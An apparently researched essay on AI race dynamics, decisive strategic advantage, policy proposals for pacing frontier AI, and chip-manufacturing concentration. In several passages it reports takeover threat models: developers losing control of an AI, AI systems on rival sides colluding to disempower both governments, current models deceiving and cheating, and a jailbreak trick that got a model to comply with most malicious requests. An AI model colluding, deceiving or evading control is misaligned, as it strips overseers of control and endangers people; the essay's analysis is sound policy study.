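Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, two computer scientists at Princeton University, go further in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025). They compare AI with electricity and the internet and expect it to take decades to transform the economy. However quickly AI methods improve, people still have to turn them into products, and organisations have to change how they work before the products do much good. These steps are slowest where mistakes are dangerous. They also distinguish an AI's capability from its power to affect the world, and think people can keep limiting that power.

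If they are right, no lead in AI is long enough to give its owner control of the world, because no AI will be able to override the people and institutions around it. In a debate recorded by the podcast company Bankless, a professor sceptical of AI hype and a former OpenAI researcher discussed whether AI is a tool that people can control, like electricity, or something closer to a new species.

Narayanan and Kapoor later made their claim more conditional. In a joint statement with the *AI 2027* team towards the end of 2025, they agreed that very strong general AI would not be a normal technology if somebody built and deployed it in the near future, but they don't expect this to happen. Their case that no developer will win therefore depends partly on a forecast of what AI will be able to do, as well as on how slowly organisations change.

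Yudkowsky agrees that institutions are slow, but thinks even decades of slow adoption would be no protection against an AI that didn't need their permission. He says scientists can already design a vaccine in a day and most of the remaining delay is bureaucracy, so an AI that did it in an hour would change little. The laws that stop people from building houses would also stop AI from building them. He therefore expects the economy to grow at about its usual rate until an AI can bypass the bureaucracy, at which point he expects it to kill everyone.

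Economic figures might also give little warning. According to *A “slow takeoff” might still look fast*, AI could improve gradually and still have no major effect on the economy until shortly before transforming it. Suppose the AI part of the economy doubles every year while the rest grows by 3%. When AI makes up 1% of the economy, it adds only about one percentage point to growth. About seven years later, it makes up half the economy and adds 50 points. Slow uptake could help a leader for a while if its rivals and its government saw ordinary growth figures and concluded that they didn't need to respond.

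Slow factories are a more serious problem for the idea of a decisive lead. In *Review of Soft Takeoff Can Still Lead to DSA*, Kokotajlo repeats his conjecture that faster progress shortens the lead a winner needs. This holds only if weapons production speeds up along with research. If AI research goes ten times faster but arms factories don't, the leader would still need weapons decades ahead of everyone else's, and a few months of faster research would not be enough to produce them. Cyberattacks are the obvious exception, since they need no factory.

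Mateusz, a researcher at Convergence Analysis, doubts that even a very large advantage would be decisive. The United States was much more powerful than its opponents in Vietnam, Afghanistan and Iraq, and he counts all three wars as abject failures. He also mentions the people of North Sentinel, an island in the Bay of Bengal, who have stone-age technology and have resisted most attempts at contact, often violently. As he acknowledges, outsiders have little to gain there, so the island is a poor test of what they could do if they wanted to. The wars are better evidence, but mainly of how hard it is to remake another country's politics. A leader that only wanted to destroy its rivals' AI projects would have an easier task.

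Mateusz adds that an AI could be capable of destabilising civilisation but not of reliably changing the world order in one country's favour. So someone can doubt that anybody will win and still think AI is extremely dangerous.

### Rivals can interfere, and the leader can lose control

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum also argue that a country that expected to fall under a rival's power would have strong incentives to sabotage the rival's AI projects or fire missiles at its data centres. They think a well-resourced attacker could stop work at a data centre almost immediately, and that nobody can currently prevent such an attack. This argument assumes that the threatened country would notice the danger in time and accept the risk of war. Better defences might also make an attack less likely to succeed.

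Finally, they question who would hold the advantage. An intelligence explosion could produce a large lead quickly, but rapid, less cautious development also makes the developer more likely to lose control of its AI. If that happened, no person or government would have a decisive strategic advantage, but power could still be concentrated in one AI.

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum say that none of these considerations is conclusive. Companies might use AI to make their systems much harder to attack, and a series of more efficient algorithms could still carry one developer far ahead. They therefore give the doubts only modest weight. In their invented table of payoffs for two rivals, each side initially gets 3 points if neither races, and a side that races alone gets 4. The doubts about decisive advantage reduce the 4 to a 3, so racing alone is no better than mutual restraint. A side that holds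 back while its rival races still gets 0.

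## Three views on policy: protect one lead, keep rivals level, or stop the race

A developer with a lead of several months could use that time to make its AI safer, to get further ahead or to take control, and outsiders may not be able to tell which it is doing. Whether to protect one lead, keep rivals level or stop the race depends partly on who, if anyone, can be trusted with such a lead.

### A wide lead for a careful leader

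Aschenbrenner wanted the United States to have a "healthy lead", large enough that the country could give up part of it for safety. Suppose the leader is 18 months ahead. It could stop improving its models for six months to test and repair them, and still be a year ahead. Working at half speed for a year would use up the same six months. In general, working at a fraction f of normal speed for T months uses up (1 − f) × T months of lead, if the rival carries on as before. A developer only two months ahead can't slow down much without losing its lead.

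Anthropic's *2028* (2026), a policy paper the company published in May, puts a number on the lead it wants. It hopes that by 2028 the United States and its allies will be 12 to 24 months ahead of China, compared with at least several months when it was writing. It names three ways to get there:

- Tighten export controls on chips and chipmaking equipment, and stop Chinese companies from getting round them by smuggling chips or renting data centres abroad.
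- Stop unauthorised *distillation*, which means training one model on the outputs of a stronger one. Anthropic says Chinese developers open thousands of fraudulent accounts to collect these outputs from American models.
- Promote American AI and hardware around the world, so that Chinese suppliers have fewer foreign markets in which to compete on cost.

Anthropic expects that a close race would lead American and Chinese companies to release models before testing them properly, and would make governments afraid to regulate. It also thinks safety talks with China will go better if America is far ahead. It argues that Chinese developers are less careful, citing a US government test in which a common trick for getting round safeguards made one DeepSeek model comply with 94% of overtly malicious requests, compared with 8% for American models. The test is good evidence about protection against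 misuse, but much weaker evidence about which country's developers would be better at controlling a superintelligence.

The paper expects a lead to compound, because a developer with more compute can run more experiments and find better algorithms, and better models then help build their successors. It doesn't predict a single moment of victory, and Anthropic says the word "race" wrongly suggests a finish line.

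This plan's obvious gap is that a lead over China doesn't let an American company slow down without losing ground to its American rivals. If Anthropic were 18 months ahead of the best Chinese developer but two months ahead of OpenAI, a six-month stop would put it four months behind OpenAI. Even in the more hopeful of Anthropic's two scenarios for 2028, a few American developers share the frontier, and each would still have a reason to hurry unless they agreed to slow down or the government made them.

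A single Western project would remove that problem. Katzke and Futerman (2024), in *The Manhattan Trap*, describe the case for such a project before arguing against it. Under this plan, a coalition of democracies would build superintelligence first, through a Manhattan-style project, and use it to protect its members against authoritarian states. Supporters think a race is inevitable and that relying on international cooperation may be dangerously naive. In 2024 the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which reports to Congress, recommended a government programme of this kind.

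With one project, the same people would hold the lead and decide how to use it, which is also the main drawback of this approach. Having an 18-month lead wouldn't oblige them to use any of it for safety, and if they used it all to get further ahead, no rival would be close enough to do much about it. The approach depends on the leader being careful and staying careful. Anthropic would also gain commercially from weaker Chinese competition. Its argument may still be right, but it needs more support than Anthropic's assurance that the leaders would be the careful ones.

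Other critics doubt that the lead is worth so much. Bauschard (2026), in *The Race to What?*, accepts that America can't simply stop while China continues. But he asks how a slightly better model turns into military domination when factories, energy, alliances and logistics matter too. He also asks why we should assume that the United States will still control AI if it becomes so powerful that none of those things matter. This is awkward for people who want a lead for military reasons, because the more decisive they expect AI to be, the harder it is to take their own control of it for granted.

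Critics also object on diplomatic grounds. Paul Triolo, in The Cairo Review's *A Costly Illusion of Control*, criticises the idea that whoever first reaches something like artificial general intelligence wins, because it makes the competition zero-sum. The Toda Peace Institute argues that a system designed by rich countries and then presented to everyone else is unlikely to get the cooperation it needs. Anthropic answers that a lead gives America influence over how China builds AI, but China might respond to a growing American lead by trying harder to close it.

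### Several rivals, each checking the others

Forethought, a research organisation, has argued against merging the Western projects into one because of concern about what the winner could do at home. In *Introducing Intelligence Age*, Ball (2026) explains why AI might make that danger worse than in the past. Rulers have always needed soldiers, police, officials and taxpayers, who can all refuse to cooperate. If machines did the fighting and the paperwork, and data centres produced the revenue, a government might not need anyone's consent, and people could lose their power even if they still voted. The essay is the first from OpenAI's Strategic Futures team, though Ball says the views are his own.

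Ball wants a balance of power in which no single actor or small group can dominate the rest. Two or three evenly matched AI companies would not be enough for him, since he rejects control of the economy by an "oligopoly" as well as by one company. Governments, smaller firms and the public would also have to keep some power. But he doesn't want to spread power as widely as possible, because he thinks a world where any malicious person can easily harm thousands or millions of others is badly balanced too.

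How to bring this about is less clear. Ball wants the law to favour individuals and small organisations wherever possible, and he wants people to be able to trace high-stakes actions by AI to a responsible human or organisation. He admits that his principles conflict, and so far they are closer to a research programme than a policy. Konwinski (2026), in *Concentration of power in AI is a risk, not a solution*, is somewhat more specific. He takes the danger of cyberattacks and biological weapons seriously, but objects that restricting access in the name of safety lets a handful of private companies decide who can work at the frontier. He proposes a shared research effort with enough resources to compete with those companies.

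Cotra considers a more direct approach, ensuring that several companies are always at the same level. She thinks this would be hard to engineer precisely, and that a tighter race would leave less slack for *alignment*, the work of making AI systems pursue the goals their makers intend. The second problem is the main drawback of keeping rivals level, because the closer they are, the more a company loses by stopping to check its work.

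She is more interested in two remedies that would let the leader keep its lead but limit what it can do with it. The first is to make companies sell any model they use internally. A company that used a new model for its own research would have to let its rivals, the police and the military buy that model too, so they wouldn't have to defend themselves against it with a much weaker one.

This rule would have some large loopholes. The leader would still own the computers, so it could run a million copies for itself while selling access to a few, or charge prices that hardly anyone could pay. It could also cut off a customer during a dispute. Some models are also dangerous to sell. Scientific American reports that Anthropic declined to release its Mythos model publicly because it was too good at finding software vulnerabilities. Under Cotra's rule, Anthropic would have to sell such a model to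 anyone or stop using it. Limiting sales to approved buyers would help, but somebody would have to choose them.

Her second remedy is to make companies train their models to obey the law rather than the company. Internal controls would make it hard for anyone, including the chief executive, to secretly train a model to do otherwise. This could work even if one company were far ahead, because its own AI would refuse to help it seize power. But it assumes that developers can reliably make an AI obey anything at all, and that the law stays sound. Linch, commenting on Cotra's article, thought it much more likely that the government would partly or fully nationalise the companies. The executive branch might then have a lot of control over what the models value.

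Both remedies need a third party to verify that companies comply. Cotra also warns that AI systems on opposing sides might work together, and neither remedy removes that danger. Rivals can restrain each other only if each controls its own AI. If the American and Chinese militaries both relied on AI with goals of its own, the two systems could cooperate to disempower both governments, even if their goals differed.

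### Why the case for racing may defeat itself

Another of Cotra's readers asked whether it would be better to stop AI from matching people at AI research. Katzke and Futerman reach a similar conclusion about superintelligence. They accept the assumptions of those who support a race, that superintelligence would give the first state to build it a decisive military advantage, and that states are well informed and care most about their own survival. They argue that three dangers follow from these assumptions.

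The first risk is war, because a nuclear power might attack the project to protect its deterrent. Katzke and Futerman see only three ways for a state to race without a serious risk of attack. Its rivals might not understand what is at stake, but the argument assumes that they do. The state might keep the project secret, but the project would probably be too big to hide. Or its rivals might think they could win the race themselves, but then the race is close and no one is sure to win.

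The second danger is loss of control. Katzke and Futerman don't estimate how likely it is, but they point out that an AI able to defeat a superpower's armed forces would also threaten the survival of the state that built it. Loss of control seems most likely during the very fast growth that a decisive advantage requires.

The third danger is that the project's success might end democracy in the country that wins the race. Whoever controlled the AI would have as great an advantage over their fellow citizens as over foreign armies. A race makes this worse because the work has to be quick and secret, so the public has no say in it.

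Katzke and Futerman conclude that states are in a *trust dilemma*, in which each side likes mutual restraint best and races only if it thinks the other will. The two sides therefore need a reliable way to check on each other. In a prisoner's dilemma, by contrast, each side does better by racing whatever the other does, so promises to stop are worth little.

This argument works well against a sprint to superintelligence for military reasons, but less well against an effort to stay generally ahead in technology, which Katzke and Futerman accept need not involve such a sprint. But that distinction may disappear if AI does the research. Anthropic's plan for a general lead relies on frontier models helping to build their successors, and it would be hard to say when that became a sprint to superintelligence.

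Verification is the weaker part of Katzke and Futerman's case. They think inspectors could easily tell a superintelligence project from civilian AI, because such a project would not be part of the ordinary economy. That looks doubtful in 2026, because the companies closest to automating AI research are selling chatbots and coding tools made from the same models. If states can't check on each other, a government that fears coming second may still race, even if it accepts everything Katzke and Futerman say about the danger.

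In *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026) think fear of a rival's AI advantage could be enough to start a war, whether or not the advantage is real. Governments can't count AI capability the way they count planes and missiles, so two rivals might each believe they were stronger. One of them might go into a crisis without knowing that the other had already hacked its systems. A race could also tempt weaker nuclear states to let AI make launch decisions. The political scientist James Fearon doubts that even a superintelligence could overcome the countermeasures that protect nuclear forces. Rendall and his colleagues reply that unjustified worries about a first strike could still make a government quick to attack.

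They also remind Americans that at most one side can win the race, and it might be China. Their most important factual claim is that China does not yet seem determined to race to superintelligence. If that is right, an American push for superintelligence could start the race it was meant to win. Anthropic, by contrast, describes a Chinese government that is highly motivated to lead in AI and has spent tens of billions of dollars on AI and chips. Both descriptions could be accurate, because a government can want the world's best AI industry without trying to build a superintelligence.

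### Pacing the frontier

In July 2026, more than 1,000 employees of frontier developers signed an open letter, *Pacing the Frontier*, calling for something milder than a stop. According to the AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier*, they asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools needed to control the pace of automated AI development. Reece (2026) quotes the letter as saying that society may need "the option to buy time". The signatories left open when the tools should be used.

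Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, went further in September. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026), he wrote that companies must slow how fast they improve their models, though they need not stop training them. He proposed three steps. First, each frontier developer would give outside evaluators the sort of access employees have. Companies in democratic countries would then agree on safety standards and limits on the speed of progress, with help from governments where the law makes this difficult. Finally, democracies would try to reach agreements with authoritarian states.

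In 2023 he saw no point in a slowdown, because the models were too weak to teach researchers much about the dangers. He compared studying them to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. Current models can deceive, cheat and carry out cyberattacks, so he thinks researchers could learn a great deal from them in an extra year or two.

Amodei still holds the first view. The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development* reports that he wants any slowdown to keep China from overtaking, and that he supports chip restrictions and measures against theft and distillation. He would slow the American companies together while holding China back. Alberto, in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*, quotes the complaint by China's state-run *Global Times* that the plan was meant to "uphold Washington's monopolistic hegemony". He also reports that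 President Trump rejected the slowdown on the grounds that "whoever wins AI wins".

By the start of December, the first step, admitting evaluators, had got furthest. Six researchers from METR, an organisation that tests AI models, have had access at Anthropic since mid-October, according to Punto Informatico's *Anthropic rallenta lo sviluppo dei modelli e chiede una legge*. OpenAI's head, Sam Altman, promised to admit evaluators too, and Elon Musk wrote "Dario is right", but Outlook India's *Why AI’s Frontier Leaders Are Warning About The Race They Started* notes that neither man fully endorsed the plan. The blogger thezvi complains in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that the companies have not given evaluators everything an employee would see, partly to protect their intellectual property.

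The other two steps have produced much less. The United States and China have agreed on a hotline for reporting AI incidents, which is useful but doesn't slow anything down. Stanton (2026) reports in *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight* that American legislation has largely stalled. The Democrats take over both houses of Congress in January and may pass a bill, but Trump could veto it.

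At the end of November, Amodei (2026) set out five principles for such a bill in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*: risk assessments, testing and audits, embedded evaluators, a speed limit on AI that builds AI, and pacing of the frontier as a whole. The speed limit, the most novel of the five, would require developers to wait 60 to 90 days before using a new frontier model in research on more capable ones. Anthropic has adopted its own 14-day wait, with an exception for safety work, and has delayed the main training of its next model by at least six weeks.

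The length of the wait matters most if an intelligence explosion begins. If each model has to help build the next, a 90-day wait allows at most four steps a year, however fast training becomes, while a 14-day wait allows 26. A legal limit on the speed of research could also reduce the danger from a single leader without making the companies level. If research sped up tenfold, a three-month lead would amount to 30 months of progress at the old speed, but if the limit held research to twice its old speed, the same lead would amount to only six months.

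Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, replied within hours. UA.News' *A six-week pause and a “cap” on superintelligence* (2026) reports that they proposed flexible limits on how much smarter than humans a superintelligence could become. Amodei's waiting period would instead slow AI's development.

Critics have raised several objections to these plans. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* points out that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original date for its next training run, so outsiders can't confirm the delay. The company also decides which research counts as safety work and is therefore exempt from the 14-day wait. Brivael Le Pogam, who co-founded an AI video company, argues in Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026) that rules only companies with large legal teams can handle would let the incumbents "close the club behind them". A law that applied only above a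 high capability threshold would spare small firms, but it could still make it harder for a new rival to reach the frontier.

Some people think a slowdown won't happen. The mathematician Noah Giansiracusa told Scientific American that there was "zero chance" of one, because Musk would never agree. When Anthropic loosened its own safety rules, its chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, said that stopping alone while competitors pressed ahead "wouldn't actually help anyone", according to Fortune (2026). The main drawback of the third view is that whoever slows down first may hand the lead to somebody less careful. A deal to prevent this would need the support of governments, which so far don't want one.

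Amodei calls stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable". Thezvi wants him to say whether he would still find it undesirable if every country and company took part. His answer would show how much of his objection is about China and how much is about giving up the benefits of AI.

### What the choice turns on

The choice of policy depends heavily on whether a follower slows down when the leader does. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* estimates that China is six to seven months behind, and would be 13 to 14 months behind if it couldn't follow American work. If American companies held back new models for six months, Chinese developers would go six months without new American models to learn from, and the real gap might hardly change. Limits on compute or on automated research would shrink the lead, but probably not eliminate it. If this is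 right, America could slow down without a treaty and still stay ahead. The estimate is uncertain, though, because nobody can observe how Chinese AI would have developed alone.

The easiest option for keeping ahead of China, a six-month delay before release, may also be the worst for the balance of power at home. It could give the leading developer six months alone with its best AI, which Cotra wants to forbid.

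The best policy also depends on how much safer the extra time would make AI. If researchers need a year or two to make advanced AI reliable, as Amodei hopes, a lead of 12 to 24 months might just be enough. If they need ten years, no plausible lead is long enough, and only an agreement to stop would give them the time. If AI is easy to control, the strongest reason for slowing down disappears, but the danger that its owner misuses it gets worse.

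Each of the three policies works only if outsiders can see what developers are doing. They would have to confirm that a leader was using its lead to work on safety, that a company was selling the same models it used itself, or that a foreign government had stopped. Six evaluators inside one company are a start, but they can't check what happens in a Chinese data centre.

Keeping developers level also requires more than one developer at the frontier. If only one or two can obtain and afford enough advanced chips, a government that wants more competition would have to supply the chips or the money itself.

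## Does chip manufacturing limit how many developers there can be?

A richer investor could help a developer that can't afford enough chips. But if factories can't make enough chips for every developer that can afford them, investors can only change which developers go without. People who expect only two or three frontier developers to remain can point out that very few companies make advanced chips, and that all of them depend on machines from a single supplier.

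### From a design to a finished chip

An AI chip begins as a design for billions of transistors, the tiny switches that do its calculations. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks the industry, estimates that chips from Nvidia, Google, Amazon, AMD and Huawei provide the vast majority of the world's dedicated AI computing power. The four American companies have no leading-edge factories, so they pay a *foundry*, a company that makes chips to other companies' designs.

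The foundry prints the design onto silicon discs called wafers by projecting patterns of light onto them layer by layer. Each generation of the process, or *node*, is named in nanometres (nm), and a smaller number means denser circuits. The OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, notes that AI chips for cloud data centres use the 3, 4 and 5 nm nodes, and that a factory needs extreme-ultraviolet (EUV) lithography machines to make chips at 5 nm or below. Only ASML, in the Netherlands, makes these machines. *The Geography of Compute*, an essay by rootnodes on the industry's history, says the company builds about forty a year for three serious customers and charges more than $200 million for each machine.

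The three customers are presumably TSMC in Taiwan, Samsung in South Korea and Intel in the United States. According to the Hoover Institution, an American think tank, these were the only companies in 2023 that could make logic chips (chips that calculate rather than store data) below 10 nm at commercial scale. TSMC makes over 90% of the world's most advanced logic chips, according to rootnodes.

TSMC's share of the whole foundry market, which includes older and simpler chips, was 75% in the third quarter of 2026. Samsung had about 6.4% and China's SMIC about 5%. Lahiri reports these Counterpoint Research figures in *What Is Going on With Taiwan Semiconductor Stock on Friday?*. Zeng (2026), in *Foundry 2.0*, expected TSMC to have 44% in 2026 of a broader market that also includes companies making chips to their own designs. The 90% figure matters most for AI, but it has the least evidence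 to support it.

Stacks of high-bandwidth memory (HBM) sit next to the processor and supply data fast enough to keep it busy. Three companies make nearly all of it. In the second quarter of 2026, SK hynix had 50% of HBM revenue, Samsung 33% and Micron 18% (the total is 101% because of rounding), according to EconoTimes' *Samsung Narrows SK hynix's HBM Revenue Lead as Share Reaches 33%* (2026). SK hynix had 58% three months earlier. The bank Bernstein estimates from Korean export statistics that Samsung overtook SK hynix in the third quarter, according to 권 (2026), *삼성전자, 3분기 HBM 매출서 SK하이닉스 추월 전망*.

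The last step, advanced packaging, joins the processor and the memory on a shared base. TSMC dominates this step too, but SemiMedia reports that two specialist packaging companies, ASE and SPIL, have picked up overflow AI chip orders.

A finished chip needs all of these parts, so the scarcest one limits how many chips can be made. If the world could make processors for 10 million AI chips but memory for only 8 million, another processor factory would not increase the number of finished chips.

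### How eighteen manufacturers became three

In 2001, 18 chipmakers had factories that could make chips at 130 nm, then the leading edge, according to SVMI's *Foundry Wars Begin*, which cites the consultancy IBS. By 2023, the Hoover Institution counted three chipmakers at the leading edge. Two large foundries, UMC and GlobalFoundries, had chosen not to invest in competing there.

The main reason is the cost of a factory. *From Moore's Law to Market Rivalry*, a paper from the International Center for Law & Economics, traces that cost from the 1960s to now. TSMC's founder, Morris Chang, gave the 3 nm estimate in the table in a 2017 interview, which The Fab's *Running Faster?* describes.

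| Period | Leading-edge process | Manufacturers | Cost of one leading-edge factory |
|---|---|---|---|
| Late 1960s | – | – | A few million dollars |
| Early 2000s | 130 nm | 18 | Low billions |
| 2023 | 3 nm | 3 (below 10 nm) | Over $15 billion (Chang's estimate) |
| 2026 | 2 nm | 3 | $10–20 billion or more (in the US, below 4 nm) |

These costs are only roughly comparable. SemiAnalysis, a chip research company, points out that TSMC's published figure for an Arizona factory covered all spending from 2021 to 2029, whereas its figure for Taiwan covered only the initial construction.

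The number of manufacturers that can survive depends on the size of the market as well as on costs. Suppose sales at a new node leave M dollars to pay for factories and research, and each manufacturer must spend F dollars to take part. At most M/F manufacturers can break even. If M is $60 billion and F is $20 billion, there is room for three. If F doubles while M stays the same, there is room for only one, but if both double, there is still room for three.

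Demand for AI chips has made the chip market much larger, which may be one reason the number of leading-edge manufacturers hasn't fallen since 2023. TechInsights' *McClean Report May 2026* says that Intel and Samsung both had 2 nm products on the market in the first quarter of 2026, ahead of TSMC. Governments also help manufacturers keep competing, and the United States now owns part of Intel. Even so, SemiAnalysis' *Clash of the Foundries* warned that rising costs could force either Samsung or Intel to leave leading-edge manufacturing.

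ICLE objects to reading too much into a count of companies or a market share. In its view, companies compete afresh at every node, and the winner has to spend most of its profits on the next one. Intel was once the world's most advanced manufacturer, but it struggled at 10 nm and TSMC overtook it. This is a good reason to doubt that TSMC's lead is permanent, but a change of leader doesn't bring back any of the 15 companies that left.

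### Why developers might not follow the same path

Like chipmakers, frontier developers spend heavily on each generation before they know what demand will be. But developers don't need to own any chips, whereas a leading-edge chipmaker needs a factory. OpenAI and Anthropic rent almost all of their computing capacity, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026).

The history of the chip industry is the best single piece of evidence that having few chipmakers need not mean having few AI developers. Until the 1980s, most chip companies both designed and manufactured their products. Independent foundries then let designers rent manufacturing capacity, paying for each wafer instead of building a factory. ICLE says that thousands of specialised design companies emerged where there had been only dozens. Design became less concentrated even as manufacturing became more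 so. In 2020, TSMC was the only independent foundry making chips at 7 and 5 nm, and many design companies were eager to have their chips made there, according to SemiMedia.

Models are also easier to copy than factories. Rootnodes describes thirty years of manufacturing knowledge at the leading edge, some of it never written down, which a rival can't recover by looking at a finished chip. A follower can distill a leader's model, and anyone can download an *open-weight model*, one whose trained parameters its maker has published. But a follower still needs chips to run the model it copies. With a perfect copy of the leader's model and a tenth of the leader's chips, it can run only about a tenth as many copies, which would matter a great deal if those copies were doing AI research.

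### Who gets chips in a shortage

A dominant supplier has good reasons to want many customers. If one company takes half of a factory's output and then halves its order, a quarter of the factory stands idle. With ten equal customers, the same cut by one of them idles only 5%. ICLE adds that different customers need chips at different times, which helps a foundry keep its expensive machines busy. A supplier with only two buyers would also have less power to set prices. Nvidia has another reason to want many buyers, because Google and Amazon design chips that compete with its own.

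In a shortage, however, small buyers can lose out even if no supplier wants to exclude them. TSMC's 3 nm lines are full, and Lahiri reports that Counterpoint expects foundries to stay busy through 2027. In October TSMC's chief executive, C. C. Wei, said he saw no sign of AI demand slowing, according to Toyo Keizai's *半導体TSMCの売上高が予想上限を超え､10～12月期も2桁増収へ*. Yet Zeng mentions a rise of just over 5% in TSMC's wafer prices, which is small for something so scarce and suggests that TSMC doesn't simply sell to the highest bidder. Who gets supplied probably depends largely on earlier commitments and long relationships, so a newcomer with plenty of cash might still have to wait.

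Prices for memory and storage have risen much faster, and the advantage of committing early is easier to see there. UA.News' *Global NAND revenue rose 23% in the third quarter of 2026* reports that the price of flash memory, which AI data centres use for storage, rose about 16% in three months. SK hynix has signed long-term agreements with 14 major customers for at least half of its production capacity in 2027 and 2028. SanDisk has sold about two-thirds of its shipments for the 2028 financial year to eight customers for at least $93.9 billion, and Kioxia has allocated all of its 2027 output.

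The market for DRAM, the working memory in servers and PCs, is similar. UDN's *TrendForce：北美CSP追加訂單驅動 第3季DRAM產業營收季增24.5%* reports that long-term agreements cap prices on nearly half of purchases. TrendForce, a market research company, expects average contract prices for ordinary DRAM to rise another 10–15% this quarter, so buyers without a cap presumably face a larger increase. Prices rose in the third quarter mainly because North American cloud companies ordered more server memory after they finished negotiating their agreements.

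These arrangements favour the *hyperscalers*, companies that own very large cloud data centres. Epoch AI estimates that Google, Microsoft, Amazon, Meta and Oracle together own more than 70% of the world's AI compute. Google alone has about a quarter, equal to around 5 million of Nvidia's H100 chips, and its own TPU chips provide almost 4 million of that. (Epoch AI converts each type of chip into *H100-equivalents* by comparing how many operations it can perform per second, which ignores differences in memory and software.)

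Google's own chips free it from relying on Nvidia, but it still needs TSMC to make them. Broadcom, which supplies Google's TPUs, is one of the large customers competing for TSMC's advanced production lines. Google is still in an unusually strong position. In *On Labs and Fabs*, Aguirre (2024) mapped 25 companies in the AI supply chain and classed Google's parent company as a frontier chip designer, cloud provider and AI laboratory, but Anthropic as only a laboratory.

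Google could use that position to deny chips to its rivals, but so far it has rented computing capacity to Anthropic, whose models compete with its own. Epoch AI notes that Anthropic also planned to buy a large number of TPUs in 2026. Anthropic rents from Amazon too, so losing access to Google's chips would hurt it much less than it would hurt a developer with no other supplier.

The number of developers the chip supply could support depends on how many chips each one needs. Epoch AI's figures imply a world total of roughly 20 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025. If nobody used the chips for anything else, that would be enough for 20 frontier developers needing 1 million each, or four needing 5 million each. Building more chips doesn't make room for more developers if each one's needs grow faster than the supply.

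There is little sign that the number of American developers has reached this limit. The jump in the number of strong developers that Artificial Analysis reported this year came during the chip shortage. Those developers may have secured their chips long before, so the effect of today's shortage on newcomers might not appear until 2027 or later.

### What happens when a government restricts the supply

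China is the closest thing to a test of whether chip supply limits the number of developers, because the United States has restricted sales of advanced chips there since October 2022. Epoch AI estimates that Chinese companies owned just over 5% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025. Their share had been falling, and each of the top American hyperscalers owned more than all of them combined.

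That estimate leaves out smuggled chips and chips that Chinese companies rent abroad. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* includes both and estimates about 2.8 million H100-equivalents, with a range of 1.8 to 4.8 million. This would be 14% of a world total of 20 million, with a range of 9% to 24%. The gap between 5% and 14% is mostly chips that Chinese companies can use but don't own, and training a model depends on access to chips rather than ownership.

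In January 2026 the US Department of Commerce stopped presuming that it would refuse licences to export chips such as Nvidia's H200 to China and Macau, and began to review applications case by case, under the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026). The exporter must certify that, for each product, it will ship no more than half as much computing power to China and Macau as it ships to American users. It must also certify that the order won't take foundry capacity away from American users, according to the law firm Baker McKenzie. These conditions give the government a say in how TSMC's scarce production is allocated.

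In November the department issued a rule on rented chips. According to The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026), suppliers now need a licence to send advanced chips to any data centre that will give companies from China and certain other countries access to more computing power than about 750 H100s provide. The rule also requires licences for shipments to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, with an exception for some American companies. Singh reports in *US moves to restrict China's remote access to AI chips* that the Institute for Progress, an American think tank, thinks remote access could make up a quarter of China's AI compute by the end of 2026 and a third a year later.

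Enforcement has been poor. *US to curb China's access to AI chips* (2026) mentions reports that the department knowingly ignored smuggling, and *Jensen Huang reinstated at Nvidia after unanimous vote* (Orton, 2026) says that Nvidia is still investigating its own compliance. Will DePue, a former OpenAI researcher, claims that DeepSeek, Moonshot, MiniMax and Ant Group all developed their latest models on Nvidia's Blackwell chips, which the United States bars from export to China. If he is right, the success of these models is weaker evidence than it seems of how far a developer can get without the best chips.

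China's production is growing but remains small. Huawei has overtaken Nvidia as the largest source of AI computing power in China, at least by the chips' rated speed. But Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* estimates that Huawei will produce less than 4% as much AI compute as Nvidia in 2026, and that this could fall to around 1% by 2028 if Huawei can't get foreign memory. Export controls also keep ASML's EUV machines out of China, so SMIC has to make advanced chips with older equipment. In memory, China's CXMT had 9% of the DRAM market in the third quarter, according to The Korea Times' *Samsung retains top spots in global DRAM market in Q3* (2026), but Counterpoint thinks that share may shrink as the Korean companies begin to supply a new generation of HBM.

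Huawei tries to make up for weaker chips by connecting more of them, up to 8,192 in its Atlas 950 system. In Asia Society's *Reporting Back from WAIC 2026*, Alvin Wang Graylin calls the scarcity of compute in China "a managed condition rather than a crisis", but it can still limit how many users a developer can serve. When Moonshot's Kimi K3 attracted more users than its servers could handle, the company stopped taking new subscriptions while it added capacity, according to Creative Strategies' *China's AI Arms Race Runs Through Its Chips*.

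Despite a severe chip shortage, at least four Chinese companies build capable models while sharing a small fraction of the world's chips, though their models are months behind the best American ones. This is fairly strong evidence that a shortage slows developers down before it drives them out. It is weaker evidence about the frontier, where being months behind may be the same as being out. The Chinese companies might also do worse without American models to learn from.

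### What would widen the supply

TSMC is building about 20 factories around the world and is considering building in Texas, Toyo Keizai reports. It has promised to invest $265 billion in the United States, and it planned to break ground on the next part of its Arizona site on 4 December. These projects will not add to chip supply quickly. The Arizona site already produces Nvidia's Blackwell chips, but rootnodes describes the project as years behind schedule and far over budget.

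Samsung and Intel could add supply sooner if designers of AI chips trusted their 2 nm processes. The products they launched early this year were phone and laptop processors, which are much smaller than AI chips and easier to make without defects. Counterpoint says Samsung still has to raise its *yield*, the proportion of chips that work, if it wants more advanced orders. Rapidus, backed by the Japanese government, hopes to become a fourth manufacturer at 2 nm. All three companies would still have to buy their EUV machines from ASML.

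Packaging seems the easiest step to expand, and Counterpoint expected packaging capacity to double in 2026. Storage may take longest, since most new flash memory capacity won't arrive until 2029 or later. More factories may not make chips cheap again. Creative Strategies' *Foundry Economics in the AI Age* argues that the cost per transistor, which used to fall with every node, is now rising at TSMC's newest nodes.

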